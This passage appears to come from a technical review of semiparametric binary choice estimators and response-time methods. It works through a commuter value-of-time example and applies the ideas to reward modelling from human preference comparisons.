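When the features were normally distributed, probit did slightly better than least squares even with skewed errors (0.50 against 0.56). With such features, probit converges to the right ratio of weights even though its link is wrong. How much a planner gains from leaving the link free therefore depends on the features as well as the errors.

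In practice, the search for the maximum is often a bigger problem than the efficiency loss, because Klein and Spady's likelihood can have many local peaks. Hjertstrand, Proctor and Westerlund (2025), in *A Simplified Klein–Spady Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, tested Klein and Spady's estimator with 1,500 observations and normal errors, starting the search from different places. Probit, the correct model for these errors, had a root mean square error of 0.12.

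| Where the search for Klein and Spady's estimate began | Root mean square error |
|---|---|
| The true coefficients | 0.11 |
| The probit estimates | 0.18 |
| The estimates from a linear regression | 0.50 |
| Five times the true sizes, ignoring signs | 6.53 |

The 0.11 is suspiciously good, since probit is efficient here. The search probably stopped close to the true values because it started there. A researcher with real data couldn't choose that starting point, because the true values would be unknown.

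Hjertstrand and colleagues found the same instability in data on the saving habits of children and adolescents. Using a Stata version of the estimator, they obtained a coefficient on maths grades, relative to impatience, of 4.5 from one starting point and −3.3 from another, both significant at the 1% level. A researcher can search from many starting points and keep the estimate with the highest likelihood, but the standard error from any one search does not show whether the likelihood is higher elsewhere.

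### How symmetry brings back the intercept

None of these estimators recovers the intercept. Raising every commuter's index by the same amount doesn't change their order, and an unrestricted link function can shift by that amount to keep the choice probabilities the same. Assuming that the errors have a zero median identifies the intercept, but only commuters whose choice probabilities are near 50% help to estimate it, which is why Cosslett found no regular estimator for it.

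If the error distribution is symmetric around zero, every level of the link helps to locate the centre, which is the point of indifference. Suppose driving is worth $2 to commuters apart from the time it saves, and let the net benefit of a trade be the value of the minutes saved minus the extra cost. With logistic errors, 73% drive when the net benefit is zero and 27% drive when it is −$4. These shares sum to 100%, so by symmetry the two trades are equally far from the point of indifference, which is therefore −$2. The trades that attract 88% and 12% have net benefits of $2 and −$6, which have the same midpoint.

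Cosslett found a finite lower bound on the variance of the intercept estimate when the error distribution is symmetric. Chen (2000), in *Efficient estimation of binary choice models under symmetry*, gave an estimator that reaches this bound and showed that symmetry can also make the estimates of the other weights more precise than Klein and Spady's.

For commuters, symmetry is a strong assumption. If 20% never consider the bus, the share who drive ranges from 20% to 100%, so it can't be symmetric around 50%. In reward learning, a developer can make the link symmetric by showing the two responses in random order, because which response counts as the first is then arbitrary.

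### When the spread of the errors differs between trades

Heteroskedastic errors, whose spread changes with the features, are the main threat to single-index estimators. Suppose the errors are logistic but their spread is twice as large when driving saves 30 minutes as when it saves 15, perhaps because more can go wrong on a long route. The weights are the same as before, so time is worth $24 an hour. The table shows the prices at which equal shares of commuters drive, and the value of time a planner would infer by treating those trades as equally attractive.

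| Share who drive | Price of saving 15 minutes | Price of saving 30 minutes | Inferred value of time, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | $2 | $4 | $8 |
| 73% | $4 | $8 | $16 |
| 50% | $6 | $12 | $24 |
| 27% | $8 | $16 | $32 |
| 12% | $10 | $20 | $40 |

Only the 50% row gives the right answer, because doubling the spread doesn't move the median. In the other rows, the planner mistakes noisier choices for weaker preferences. If the data cover all five rows evenly, the mistakes may roughly cancel. But suppose the prices run only from $2 to $4 for 15 minutes and from $4 to $8 for 30, so that between 73% and 88% of commuters drive. Rank correlation will then converge to a value between $8 and $16 an hour, and more data will only make the wrong answer look more certain. From the same data, maximum score could give only a lower bound of $16 an hour on the value of time, but that bound would be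 correct.

A logit would go wrong here too, since it also assumes a constant spread. Single-index estimators relax the logit's assumption about the shape of the errors, but Manski and Thompson's simulations suggested that an uneven spread does more harm than a wrong shape. Ichimura's and Klein and Spady's estimators still work if the spread varies only with the index, and so do Cosslett's and Han's if the share who drive also keeps rising with the index. But in the table, the spread depends on the minutes saved, so the share who drive can differ between two trades with the same index.

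A planner can look for signs that real errors are this uneven by estimating the value of time separately at different shares. The estimates should agree if the link is common and the index is right. A planner who had only the first two rows would get $8 and $16, and could tell that the assumption had failed, but getting $24 would require extrapolating to a 50% share that the data don't contain.

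## The case for keeping a fixed logistic error

Estimating the link from the data protects the planner from assuming the wrong error shape, but not from errors whose spread varies. It also makes the estimates less precise and takes more computing. A planner might therefore keep the logit while accepting that the true errors are probably not logistic. The logit is easy to fit, and under some conditions it gives the right value of time even when its link is wrong.

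### A likelihood with one peak

Write Λ(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−v)) for the logistic link. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights is

Σ (Y − Λ(x′b))·x,

and its second derivative is −Σ Λ(x′b)(1 − Λ(x′b))·xx′. Since Λ(1 − Λ) is always positive, the log-likelihood is concave: it never curves upward in any direction. A search that keeps climbing reaches the same peak wherever it starts. Klein and Spady's likelihood has no such guarantee. The logit has no finite peak if some set of weights predicts every choice correctly, because the likelihood then keeps rising as the weights grow. This can easily happen with thousands of features and few comparisons.

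The estimates converge at the root-n rate and are normally distributed in large samples, so any statistics package can report standard errors. The default standard errors assume that the link is correct. Chang, Park and Yan (2025), in *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, recommend replacing them with robust standard errors, which most packages also offer.

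Ordinary software can also fit a model that assumes only a zero median. Blevins and Khan (2012), in *Local NLLS Estimation of Semiparametric Binary Choice Models*, fix one weight at 1 and choose the others to minimise

Σ (Y − Φ(x′b/h))²,

where h is a bandwidth that shrinks as the sample grows. Apart from the fixed weight and the division by h, this is a probit fitted by least squares, which Stata can do. As h shrinks, Φ approaches a step and the sum approaches the number of wrong predictions, as in maximum score. In a simulation with 100 observations, one skewed feature and normal errors, the root mean square error for a coefficient of −1 was 0.40, compared with 0.79 to 1.96 for three versions of Horowitz's smoothed estimator.

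But these estimates converge no faster than the cube-root rate. Their leading bias is proportional to the bandwidth h, so a researcher can cancel it by doubling the estimate from one bandwidth and subtracting the estimate from a bandwidth twice as wide. This improves the rate to n^(−2/5). The software's default standard errors are still wrong, and the search can stop at a local minimum. The logit's practical advantages are therefore its single-peaked likelihood and faster convergence, more than the availability of software.

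### Why a wrong link can still give the right trade-off

Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, gave conditions under which a likelihood with the wrong error distribution still recovers the weights up to scale. In a large sample, the logit's intercept k and weights b settle where the average slope of the log-likelihood is zero:

E[P(x) − Λ(k + x′b)] = 0

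E[(P(x) − Λ(k + x′b))·x] = 0,

where P(x) is the true share of drivers. The first equation makes the predictions right on average. The second line contains one equation per feature and makes the prediction errors uncorrelated with minutes and with dollars.

Let v = x′b₀ be the true index, and suppose the share who drive depends only on v, through some link G. Now try weights of the form c·b₀, so that the prediction error G(v) − Λ(k + cv) also depends only on v. Among commuters with the same index, this error is the same for everyone, so all that matters about the features is their average at each value of v. Ruud's condition is that these averages move along a straight line:

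E[x | v] = a·v + d,

where a and d are fixed lists of numbers, one per feature. Substituting this into the second line turns every feature's equation into a weighted sum of just two equations:

E[G(v) − Λ(k + cv)] = 0

E[(G(v) − Λ(k + cv))·v] = 0.

With 4,096 features, the 4,097 equations reduce to two equations in two unknowns, k and c. If some k and c solve these two, they also solve all the original equations. The log-likelihood has only one peak, so the logit must then converge to that solution, and its weights are c times the true ones. Since c cancels from the ratio, the planner still gets $24 an hour.

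The condition holds when the features have an elliptical distribution, meaning that points of equal probability density lie on ellipses, all with the same centre and shape. The normal distribution and the heavier-tailed t distribution are both examples. This explains why probit did well in Ichimura's simulations with normal features and skewed errors.

Chang and colleagues noticed that Ruud had assumed the two equations had a solution and had not shown that c was positive. If c were zero, the logit estimates would imply that time and money didn't matter, and if it were negative, every sign would be reversed. To prove that a solution with positive c exists, they increase c from zero, adjusting k so that the first equation always holds. At c = 0, the logit predicts the same share for everyone, but commuters with a high index drive more often, so the left side of the second equation is positive.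 When c is very large, the predictions are nearly all 0% or 100% and rise too steeply with the index, so the left side is negative. It must therefore cross zero at some positive c.

The first step works if the share who drive rises with the index, as it does when errors are independent of the features. But Chang and colleagues state the theorem for errors whose spread may vary with the index, and the step can fail when it does. Suppose half the commuters have an index of 1 and 90% of them drive, while the other half have an index of 10 but such spread-out errors that only 51% drive. The median error is zero in both groups, yet a logit with an intercept would estimate a negative c. Manski and Thompson's simulations produced the same reversal. *Active sets of predictors for misspecified logistic regression* (Kubkowski and Mielniczuk, 2016) gives a safer condition, which is that c is not zero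 if the choice and the true index are correlated.

Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved that the result holds not only for the logit but for any method that minimises a convex criterion, including ordinary least squares. If the features meet Ruud's condition, a planner could regress choices coded as zeros and ones on minutes and dollars, without a choice model, and the ratio of the coefficients would converge to the value of time. Li and Duan also showed that with elliptical features, the usual tests of whether a weight is zero are valid after a simple rescaling.

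### Maximum score with a smooth loss

In *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, Liu and colleagues reach a similar result from the median restriction. They replace maximum score's points with a smooth function φ, so that the objective becomes

Σ [Y·φ(x′b) + (1 − Y)·φ(−x′b)].

The function φ must be strictly increasing and strictly concave. If φ(u) = −log(1 + exp(−u)), the objective is the logit log-likelihood without an intercept. Other choices of φ give the probit likelihood and the smooth pseudo-Huber loss.

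To simplify the argument, Liu and colleagues centre the features at zero. They assume that the share who drive depends only on the index v, and is above half when v is positive and below half when it is negative. They also assume a version of Ruud's condition, that at each v the average of any weighted sum of the features is proportional to v. The index that any candidate b gives a commuter can then be written as

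x′b = a·v + W,

where W averages zero among commuters with the same v. Because φ is concave, variation in W can only lower the average score, by Jensen's inequality. The weights a·b₀, which produce the same index without W, therefore score at least as well as b. So the best candidate is a multiple of the true weights. The multiple is positive because predictions on the majority's side of the threshold score higher. This argument doesn't need the share to rise with the index, because without an intercept the predicted share is always 50% when the index is zero.

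Under these conditions, the weights that maximise the smooth objective in the population also maximise the expected number of correct predictions. This doesn't contradict Horowitz's proof that no estimator can reach the root-n rate under the median restriction alone, because Liu and colleagues assume more about both the errors and the features.

The table compares three smooth losses on simulated choices with two features, which had a correlation of 0.5 and equal true weights. It gives the root mean square error of the estimated direction of b, in radians, over 10,000 replications.

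| Features | Maximum score, n = 250 | Maximum score, n = 1,000 | Logistic loss, n = 250 | Logistic loss, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.373 | 0.242 | 0.202 | 0.101 |
| t, with 5 degrees of freedom | 0.342 | 0.218 | 0.176 | 0.088 |
| Laplace | 0.401 | 0.260 | 0.216 | 0.108 |

Quadrupling the data halved the logistic loss's estimation error, as the root-n rate implies, and reduced maximum score's by about 35%. The true ratio of the weights was 1. With 1,000 observations and normal features, a typical error would put the estimated ratio at about 0.82 or 1.23 for the logistic loss, and at about 0.60 or 1.66 for maximum score. The logistic loss's 95% confidence intervals, computed from robust standard errors, contained the true direction 94.5% of the time.

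These are good results for the logit, but the simulated errors were themselves logistic, so the logistic loss was the true likelihood and would have converged at the root-n rate whatever the distribution of the features. All three feature distributions were also elliptical. The simulation confirms the theory where its conditions hold, but it doesn't test how the logistic loss performs when the errors have another shape or the features are skewed.

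The probit loss had an even lower error, 0.082, for normal features and 1,000 observations. This is surprising because no well-behaved estimator should beat the true likelihood in large samples, and the logistic loss's error of 0.101 is already about the theoretical minimum for this design. The probit figures therefore need checking before anyone uses them to justify choosing the probit loss.

### How skewed features distort the trade-off

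Commuting data are unlikely to be elliptically distributed. Suppose, for example, that driving would save most commuters in the data 10 minutes and a few of them 40. The weights are 0.2 per minute and 0.5 per dollar, as before. Errors are logistic, except that 10% of commuters answer at random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed about their raters. The planner fits an ordinary logit with an intercept.

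| Minutes saved | Extra cost | True index | Share who drive | Index fitted by the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6 | −1 | 29.2% | −0.89 |
| 10 | $2 | 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 40 | $8 | 4 | 93.4% | 2.65 |

The logit has three unknowns and three shares to match, so it matches them exactly, however many commuters face each trade. Between the first two rows, a $4 fall in price raises the fitted index by 1.77, which makes the weight on a dollar 0.443. Between the last two, 30 more minutes at $6 more raise the index by 1.76. The $6 alone lowers it by 2.66, so the 30 minutes must add 4.42, which makes the weight on a minute 0.147. The ratio of the two weights values time at $20 an hour instead of $24. The intercept also implies that commuters would pay 67 cents for driving itself, although its true value to them is zero.

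More data would not correct the mistake, and no test of fit on these three trades could detect it. Random answers make the link level off below 100%, and the only trade near the top is the one that saves 40 minutes. The logit keeps rising toward 100%, so it fits the low share on that trade by giving minutes too little weight. Ruud's condition fails because average minutes stay at 10 as the index goes from −1 to 1, then jump to 40. From the same shares, a planner who assumed only a common rising link could correctly conclude that 30 minutes are worth more than $6, or $12 an hour, though this bound is loose.

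Kubkowski and Mielniczuk prove that even when the true link always rises, the features can be distributed so that a logit gives zero weight to every feature that matters and nonzero weight to features that don't. This can happen when an irrelevant feature is a curved function of a relevant one. Suppose commuters care only about minutes, but the data also contain a comfort rating that equals the log odds of driving at each number of minutes. The logit then fits perfectly using the rating alone.

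Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, worked out how large the error from least squares can be. Suppose two features are spread evenly over a square, one true weight is a third of the other, and the average outcome rises with the index. The estimated direction can then be at most 12.5 degrees off, though some other ratios of the weights allow larger errors. Even 12.5 degrees can distort a trade-off substantially, since in the worst case the true ratio of one third is estimated as 0.6. That case requires a link that is flat in the middle and steep at both ends, meaning that commuters ignore moderate differences and respond sharply to large ones. With a more ordinary link, the error would usually be smaller.

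Having many features, as reward models do, may help. Kubkowski and Mielniczuk cite earlier work showing that as the number of features grows, Ruud's condition comes close to holding for most possible directions of the weights, though the true weights may point in one of the exceptional directions. Another remedy, which Chang and colleagues trace to later work by Ruud and Whitney Newey, is to reweight the observations so that the features are roughly normally distributed. Each observation's weight is the normal density at its features divided by their estimated density. Estimating that density is feasible for two features, such as minutes and dollars, but not for 4,096.

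Neither remedy deals with unequal noise. Take two trades from the earlier example in which the errors are twice as spread out when driving saves 30 minutes. Saving 15 minutes for $2 attracts 88% of commuters, and saving 30 minutes for $8 attracts 73%. A logit without an intercept converts these shares into

15β₁ − 2β₂ = 2

30β₁ − 8β₂ = 1,

so β₁ is 0.233, β₂ is 0.75 and time appears to be worth $18.67 an hour. Elliptical features would not guarantee the right answer here, because Ruud's result also requires the error distribution to depend on the features only through the index.

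### Evidence from labour participation

These examples show that a logit can go wrong, but not how often it does in practice. *Parametric and Semi-parametric Estimation of the Binary Response Model* (Gerfin, 1996) compares a probit with three semiparametric estimators on data about whether married women in Switzerland and Germany took part in the labour market. According to the data documentation on Quantargo, the Swiss sample has 872 observations, with features including age, education, other income, number of children and whether the person is a foreigner. Counts and yes-or-no features can't be elliptically distributed, so Ruud's theorem does not guarantee that the probit's weights are right.

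On the Swiss data, Gerfin could not reject the probit, and all the models gave similar results. On the German data, the tests rejected the probit, but its coefficients were still close to the semiparametric ones. This supports the view that a wrong link often has little effect on estimated trade-offs. But it is only one application, and the Swiss sample of 872 may be too small to reveal a moderate departure from normal errors.

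The predicted probabilities in the German data, however, differed systematically between the models for part of the sample. Ruud's theorem doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities either, because it recovers the weights only up to scale. A planner whose features are elliptically distributed could learn from a logit that time is worth $24 an hour and still predict the wrong number of drivers after a price rise.

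### Rewards used only for ranking

Someone who only wants to choose the best of several responses doesn't need the choice probabilities. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model used in this way needs only what they call order consistency, which means that a truly better response always gets a higher score. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward meets this condition. On this view, a logistic link that distorts the differences between rewards does no harm as long as the order is right.

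A Bradley–Terry model that gives each response its own score can rank responses correctly even if the true errors are far from logistic. Maximum likelihood makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so if annotators compare every pair equally often, a response with more wins gets a higher score. If the same increasing link function applies to every pair, better responses win more often, and with enough data the scores put the responses in the right order.

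But when annotators compare only some of the pairs, the wrong link can reverse the order. Suppose responses A, B, C and D to one prompt have true rewards of 6, 5, 3 and 0, and 10% of answers are again random. Annotators compare A with D, C with D, and B with C.

| Comparison | True gap | Share preferring the better response | Gap fitted by Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | 6 | 94.8% | 2.90 |
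| C over D | 3 | 90.7% | 2.28 |
| B over C | 2 | 84.3% | 1.68 |

The model places A 2.90 above D and B 2.28 + 1.68 = 3.96 above D, so it ranks B over A even though A is better. Random answers shrink one large gap more than they shrink two smaller ones. Sun and colleagues note that in reward modelling, annotators typically compare each response only once, so the model has to score responses from their features. The ranking then depends on the trade-offs between features, which a wrong link can distort, as in the commuter example.

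Sun and colleagues use order consistency to argue that the Bradley–Terry model is unnecessary, not that its link is safe. They instead train an ordinary classifier to predict from a response alone whether it will win, and use the log odds as its score. They also prove that a model that agrees with the annotators often enough will mostly get the true order right, but the theorem requires more than 85% agreement. Even a perfect model agrees with annotators only as often as they are right, so the theorem does not cover annotators who are wrong 15% of the time or more.

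Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets about helpful and harmless responses. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of annotators, with added noise that made between 5% and 38% of them wrong. Sun and colleagues used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses, then scored the picks with the existing model. The classifiers generally did better, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

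The added noise was logistic, so the Bradley–Terry model had the right link in every run. It still usually lost, so the right link was evidently not enough to make it the better method with noisy labels and a limited number of comparisons. Because no run used a wrong link, the experiments do not measure how much worse the model would have done with one. They also cover only picking the best response from a list, whereas a policy trained with a divergence penalty depends on the sizes of the reward gaps as well as their order.

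## Adding data beyond the choice itself

Every method so far has needed an assumption about the link, the median or the features to recover the weights from choices. Some researchers instead collect more data by varying a price, recording how long people take to answer, or asking them to grade the options. These data require their own assumptions, but researchers can sometimes design the study so that those assumptions hold.

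### Tracing out the errors with a price

Suppose a transport agency gives each commuter a random price for driving, anywhere from $10 less than the bus to $30 more. Let W be the most that a commuter would pay to drive, which includes the value of the time saved and everything in the error. The commuter drives when W is at least the price p, so

P(drive | p) = P(W ≥ p).

If 73% of commuters drive at $4 and 27% drive at $8, then 46% have a W between $4 and $8. By comparing these shares at enough prices, the planner can recover the whole distribution of W without assuming its shape.

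Lewbel (2000), in *Semiparametric qualitative response model estimation with unknown heteroscedasticity or instrumental variables*, used a feature of this kind, now called a special regressor, to build estimators that closely resemble least squares. In the example, prices are spread evenly over a $40 range. The planner assigns 40 to each commuter who drives at a positive price, −40 to each who takes the bus at a negative price, and zero to everyone else. The average of these numbers is the mean of W, because it adds up the share who drive across all positive prices and subtracts the share who take the bus across all negative prices. With the usual weights and logistic errors, the mean is $6 when driving saves 15 minutes and $12 when it saves 30. An ordinary regression of the numbers on minutes saved therefore gives the value of time directly in money, at 40 cents a minute, or $24 an hour.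 If the prices weren't spread evenly, the planner would replace the 40 with one divided by the density at the price each commuter faced.

This works if the errors average zero on every route, even if their spread or shape differs between routes. In Manski's results, assuming only a mean of zero was not enough to learn anything about utility. The price adds the missing information, but its effect must be known, so that an extra dollar makes driving exactly one dollar less attractive to everyone. The price must also be independent of the errors once the other features are fixed, which random assignment ensures. Ordinary tolls might fail this condition, for example if the operator charges more on rainy days, when people are keener to drive.

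The third condition is that the prices cover the whole range of W. *Identification and information in monotone binary models* (Magnac and Maurin, 2006) shows that independence alone isn't enough. If the agency never charged more than $10, 12% of commuters would still drive at the top price, and the data wouldn't show whether their average W was $12 or $50. Every extra $10 in that average would add about $1.20 to the overall mean. The data would still show that the median is $6.

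A wider range of prices makes the estimates noisier. With 1,000 commuters who all save 15 minutes, about 95% of estimates would fall within $0.90 of $6. Doubling the price range would increase that margin by nearly half.

Comparisons between two language-model responses have no price. A developer could add one by offering users a credit of random size to accept the response they like less, but some credits would have to be large enough that almost anyone would take them.

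### When response times reveal a preference

People usually take longer over close decisions. Psychologists have found this even when the question is which of two numbers is larger. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, use this regularity instead of assuming a shape for the error distribution. They assume that a person answers faster when the utility difference at that moment, including the error, is larger in favor of either option, but they don't assume how much faster.

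In the earlier example, a planner who wrongly valued time at $6 an hour could still explain why 73% of commuters drive by supposing that the error was 6 for those commuters and about −16.2 for the rest. The total difference would then be 1 for the drivers and about −21 for the bus riders, so the bus riders would answer much faster. If they don't, the planner can reject that explanation.

Let p be the share who choose the car, and let F_car(t) and F_bus(t) be the shares of car choosers and bus choosers who have answered by time t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the car's systematic utility is at least as high as the bus's if

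(1 − p)·F_bus(t) ≤ p·F_car(t) for every t.

This means that at every moment, at least as many people have chosen the car as the bus. Everyone who has answered by a given time has a total difference of at least some size c, in either direction. So for every c, differences of at least c are at least as common in the car's favour as in the bus's. Summing over every c shows that the average difference can't favour the bus. That average is the systematic utility difference, because the errors average zero.

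The bus riders can answer somewhat faster than the drivers without changing the conclusion. Suppose 20% of the drivers and 50% of the bus riders have answered after two seconds. Those drivers are 14.6% of all commuters and those bus riders are 13.5%, so the condition holds at that time. If 60% of the bus riders had answered, they would be 16.2% of all commuters, the condition would fail, and the planner could conclude nothing. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that the condition always holds for the better option if the errors are symmetric, as in a logit or probit. A planner who was right to assume a logit would therefore still identify the better option by using the condition instead.

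With symmetric errors, response times can also show which of two utility gaps is larger, even if errors are more spread out in one comparison. Suppose response C beats response A 75% of the time. The total difference (the true gap plus the error) then favours A 25% of the time and, by symmetry, exceeds twice the true gap equally often. The people whose difference exceeds twice the gap are the fastest third of those who chose C, since 25 is a third of 75. The time by which that third have answered therefore depends only on the size of the gap. If C beats B 90% of the time, the matching group is the fastest ninth.

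Suppose those times are eight seconds for C against A and five seconds for C against B. The shorter time means that C's lead over B is larger than its lead over A, so A is better than B, even though nobody has compared A with B. Average or median times could give the wrong answer. The method assumes that a gap of a given size takes equally long to judge in both comparisons.

### Estimators that assume a drift-diffusion process

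These results require many answers to the same question. Reward datasets often contain one answer per pair, so researchers have to combine different pairs, usually with a model of how people decide. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence starts at zero and follows a random path that drifts towards the better option at a speed d, the utility gap. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a or −a, where a larger a means more caution. The probability of choosing the better option is

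1 / (1 + exp(−2ad)),

which is the logit formula. The average decision time is (a/d)·tanh(ad), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. If a choice counts as 1 for one option and −1 for the other, the average choice is tanh(ad). Dividing the average choice by the average time leaves d/a, which is proportional to the utility gap.

The table shows how choices and times change as the gap grows. Times are relative to the average for two equally good options.

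| Gap on the logit scale | Share who choose the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

A researcher would need about 200 choices to distinguish a utility gap of 4 from a gap of 8, but only about 20 decision times. Decision times therefore help most when one option has much higher utility than the other.

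Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, divide the average choice by the average response time for each pair, then regress these ratios on the features. They tested this on a bandit problem, in which a program chooses which pairs to ask about and must find the best option within a fixed total time. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated new answers from it. The program picked the wrong option less often when it used both choices and times than when it used choices alone.

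Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapted the idea to reward models with one answer per pair. They first make rough estimates of the reward gap, r̃, and of the average decision time, t̂. Setting a to 1, they then choose the reward gaps r that minimise

Σ (Y − (T − t̂)·r̃ − r·t̂)²,

where Y is the choice, coded 1 or −1, and T is the decision time. The term with r̃ cancels the main effect of errors in the rough estimates, leaving only their squares and products, much as in Klein and Spady's method.

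In one simulation, Sawarni and colleagues used random neural networks as the true rewards and drew 2,000 comparisons. Adding response times reduced the mean squared error of the estimated rewards from 13.1 to 9.3 when a was 0.5, and from 20.2 to 10.1 when a was 2.5. The reward lost by picking the worse of two new options fell by only 15% and 18%, respectively, so response times improved the estimated sizes of the gaps between rewards more than the rankings. The method also did better with response times on a dataset of about 500,000 image comparisons, where an existing reward model was used in place of people's true preferences.

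Sawarni and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, simulated every response time from the drift-diffusion model. Their results show how much response times would help if people decided as the model describes. These results don't help someone who doubts the logistic link, because the drift-diffusion model implies that link and adds assumptions about timing.

### Estimators that assume less about timing

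Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, choose a function g of the options to minimise

Σ (½·T·g² − Y·g).

If g is flexible enough, the minimum is at the average choice divided by the average time, whatever the distributions of choices and times. In the drift-diffusion model, this ratio is the utility gap divided by a, even if the evidence starts at a random point instead of zero. The ratio means something else in a race model, where evidence for each option builds up separately and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen. So the researcher can estimate the ratio without knowing the distributions, but needs a model of the decision to convert it into utility.

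Echenique and colleagues tested the method on real response times. One hundred people each made about 141 choices between a sum of money now and $10 later. The models learned from each person's first 100 choices and predicted the rest.

| Model | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Drift-diffusion, choices and times | 6.3% |
| Drift-diffusion, choices only | 7.5% |
| Race model, choices and times | 12.2% |

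Adding response times led to about one fewer mistake for every two people. It had a clearer effect on the estimated preferences. For almost 90% of participants, the estimates showed more patience than those based on choices alone.

The same data give a reason to doubt the drift-diffusion model. About 95% of response times fell within one standard deviation of the model's prediction. The fitted model implies a figure between about 70% and 83%, so real times varied less than it predicted. One possible reason is that each response time included a fairly constant delay for reading the question.

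Echenique and colleagues also note that combining choices with response times can recover caution and preference separately. In the earlier commuter example, the group that hurried through the survey appeared to care half as much about time and money as the careful group, although both groups had the same weights. In the drift-diffusion model, hurrying means a smaller a. The log odds of a choice are 2ad, and the ratio of the average choice to the average response time is d/a. Multiplying them gives 2d², which doesn't depend on a, so the two groups would have the same estimated utility gap. This assumes that the evidence has the same amount of noise per second in both groups.

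In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use only the order of response times. They group comparisons whose response times should be comparable, such as those by one annotator, and rank each group from fastest to slowest. They then train the reward model so that faster comparisons tend to have larger reward gaps. The assumption about time is weak, since faster answers need only mean stronger preferences within each group. But the method still fixes the error distribution, because it fits the rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the logit from choices to rankings. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

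With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model responses, with four judgements per pair. Real response times performed poorly. Ranking comparisons by how much the four annotators agreed worked better, raising the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. But agreement is more choice data, and using it to measure preference strength brings back the assumption that equal choice shares mean equal utility gaps.

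### Reading time and distraction

An annotator may answer slowly because the responses are long or because of an interruption. How much this matters depends on which times the researcher compares. When many people judge the same pair, they all read the same text, so its length slows them whichever response they choose. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that their condition also remains valid with random delays, as long as these are independent of the utility difference and don't systematically reverse its relationship with time.

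Careless annotators are a more serious problem. Suppose 60% of annotators pick the longer response within seconds, while the other 40% read both carefully and prefer the shorter one. The longer response would be chosen more often and faster, so the condition would hold, but we would infer that the wrong response is better.

Differences in reading length are a problem for methods that compare times across pairs. Suppose two pairs have the same large utility gap and each takes four seconds of thought, but one takes ten seconds to read and the other takes 40. Nearly everyone chooses the better response in both pairs, so the average choice is about the same. A researcher who divided the average choice by the total time, 14 seconds for one pair and 44 for the other, would conclude that the gap was about three times as large in the shorter pair.

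Li and colleagues found that ignoring the time people spend taking in the question made little difference, but they assumed this time was the same for every question. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that it may depend on the text. Kaufmann and colleagues grouped comparisons by length as well as by annotator, but response times still didn't help on MultiPref. They suspect the recorded times included other tasks, since annotators also had to rate and justify their choices. Li and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to filter out inattentive answers. So far, the evidence supports using response times for short questions in a laboratory, but not for long texts judged by crowdworkers.

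### Two thresholds for each response

Asking people to grade responses one at a time can provide information that comparisons don't. Suppose annotators disagree more about response A than about response B, but rate them equally on average. With normal errors, comparisons between A and B split evenly no matter how much annotators disagree about each. Comparisons with other responses could show that A's spread is larger, but not the scale or location of the rewards.

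*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* resolves both ambiguities with two thresholds, or anchors. Suppose annotators also say whether each response is acceptable and whether it is excellent, and let those thresholds be 0 and 10 on the reward scale. If a response has mean r and spread s, the shares of annotators who place it above them are

q₁ = Φ(r/s) and q₂ = Φ((r − 10)/s).

Applying the inverse of Φ to each share gives z₁ = r/s and z₂ = (r − 10)/s. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives s = 10/(z₁ − z₂), and then r = s·z₁.

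| Response | Acceptable | Excellent | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| B | 97.7% | 50% | 10 | 5 |

If annotators apply the same thresholds to every prompt, the scores are also comparable across prompts, so a developer could tell whether a poem is better than an answer about taxes.

The solution depends on assuming a normal distribution. A threshold works like a price in Lewbel's method, because it shows what share of people value the response above a given amount. Two such shares determine a normal curve, but an unknown distribution would need many more thresholds. In the experiments, the labels came from cutting the scores of other reward models and language-model judges at two levels, so they don't measure how much human annotators disagree about a response. The method still outperformed its rivals on four datasets with divided preferences, in both reward-model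 evaluations and policy training, so the labels contained useful information whether or not they recovered the true spread.

### When strength labels fix the scale

Some datasets record whether the preferred response was slightly or much better. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* gives the exact condition under which such labels can determine a prompt's noise scale, if the trained policy needs that scale at all. Each label corresponds to a known margin m in reward units, and each comparison has a score

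(reward gap − m)/q,

where q is the unknown scale.

Suppose the labels rate A one unit better than B, B one unit better than C, and A two units better than C. Because the first two margins add up to the third, a change in q can be offset by adjusting the three rewards, which leaves every score the same, so the scores don't determine q. If the label for A over C is also one unit, adding the scores for A over B and B over C, then subtracting the score for A over C, cancels the rewards and leaves −1/q. A result of −0.5 then means that q is 2. In general, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* proves that the scores determine the scale if and only if no set of numbers, one per response, has differences equal to all the margins.

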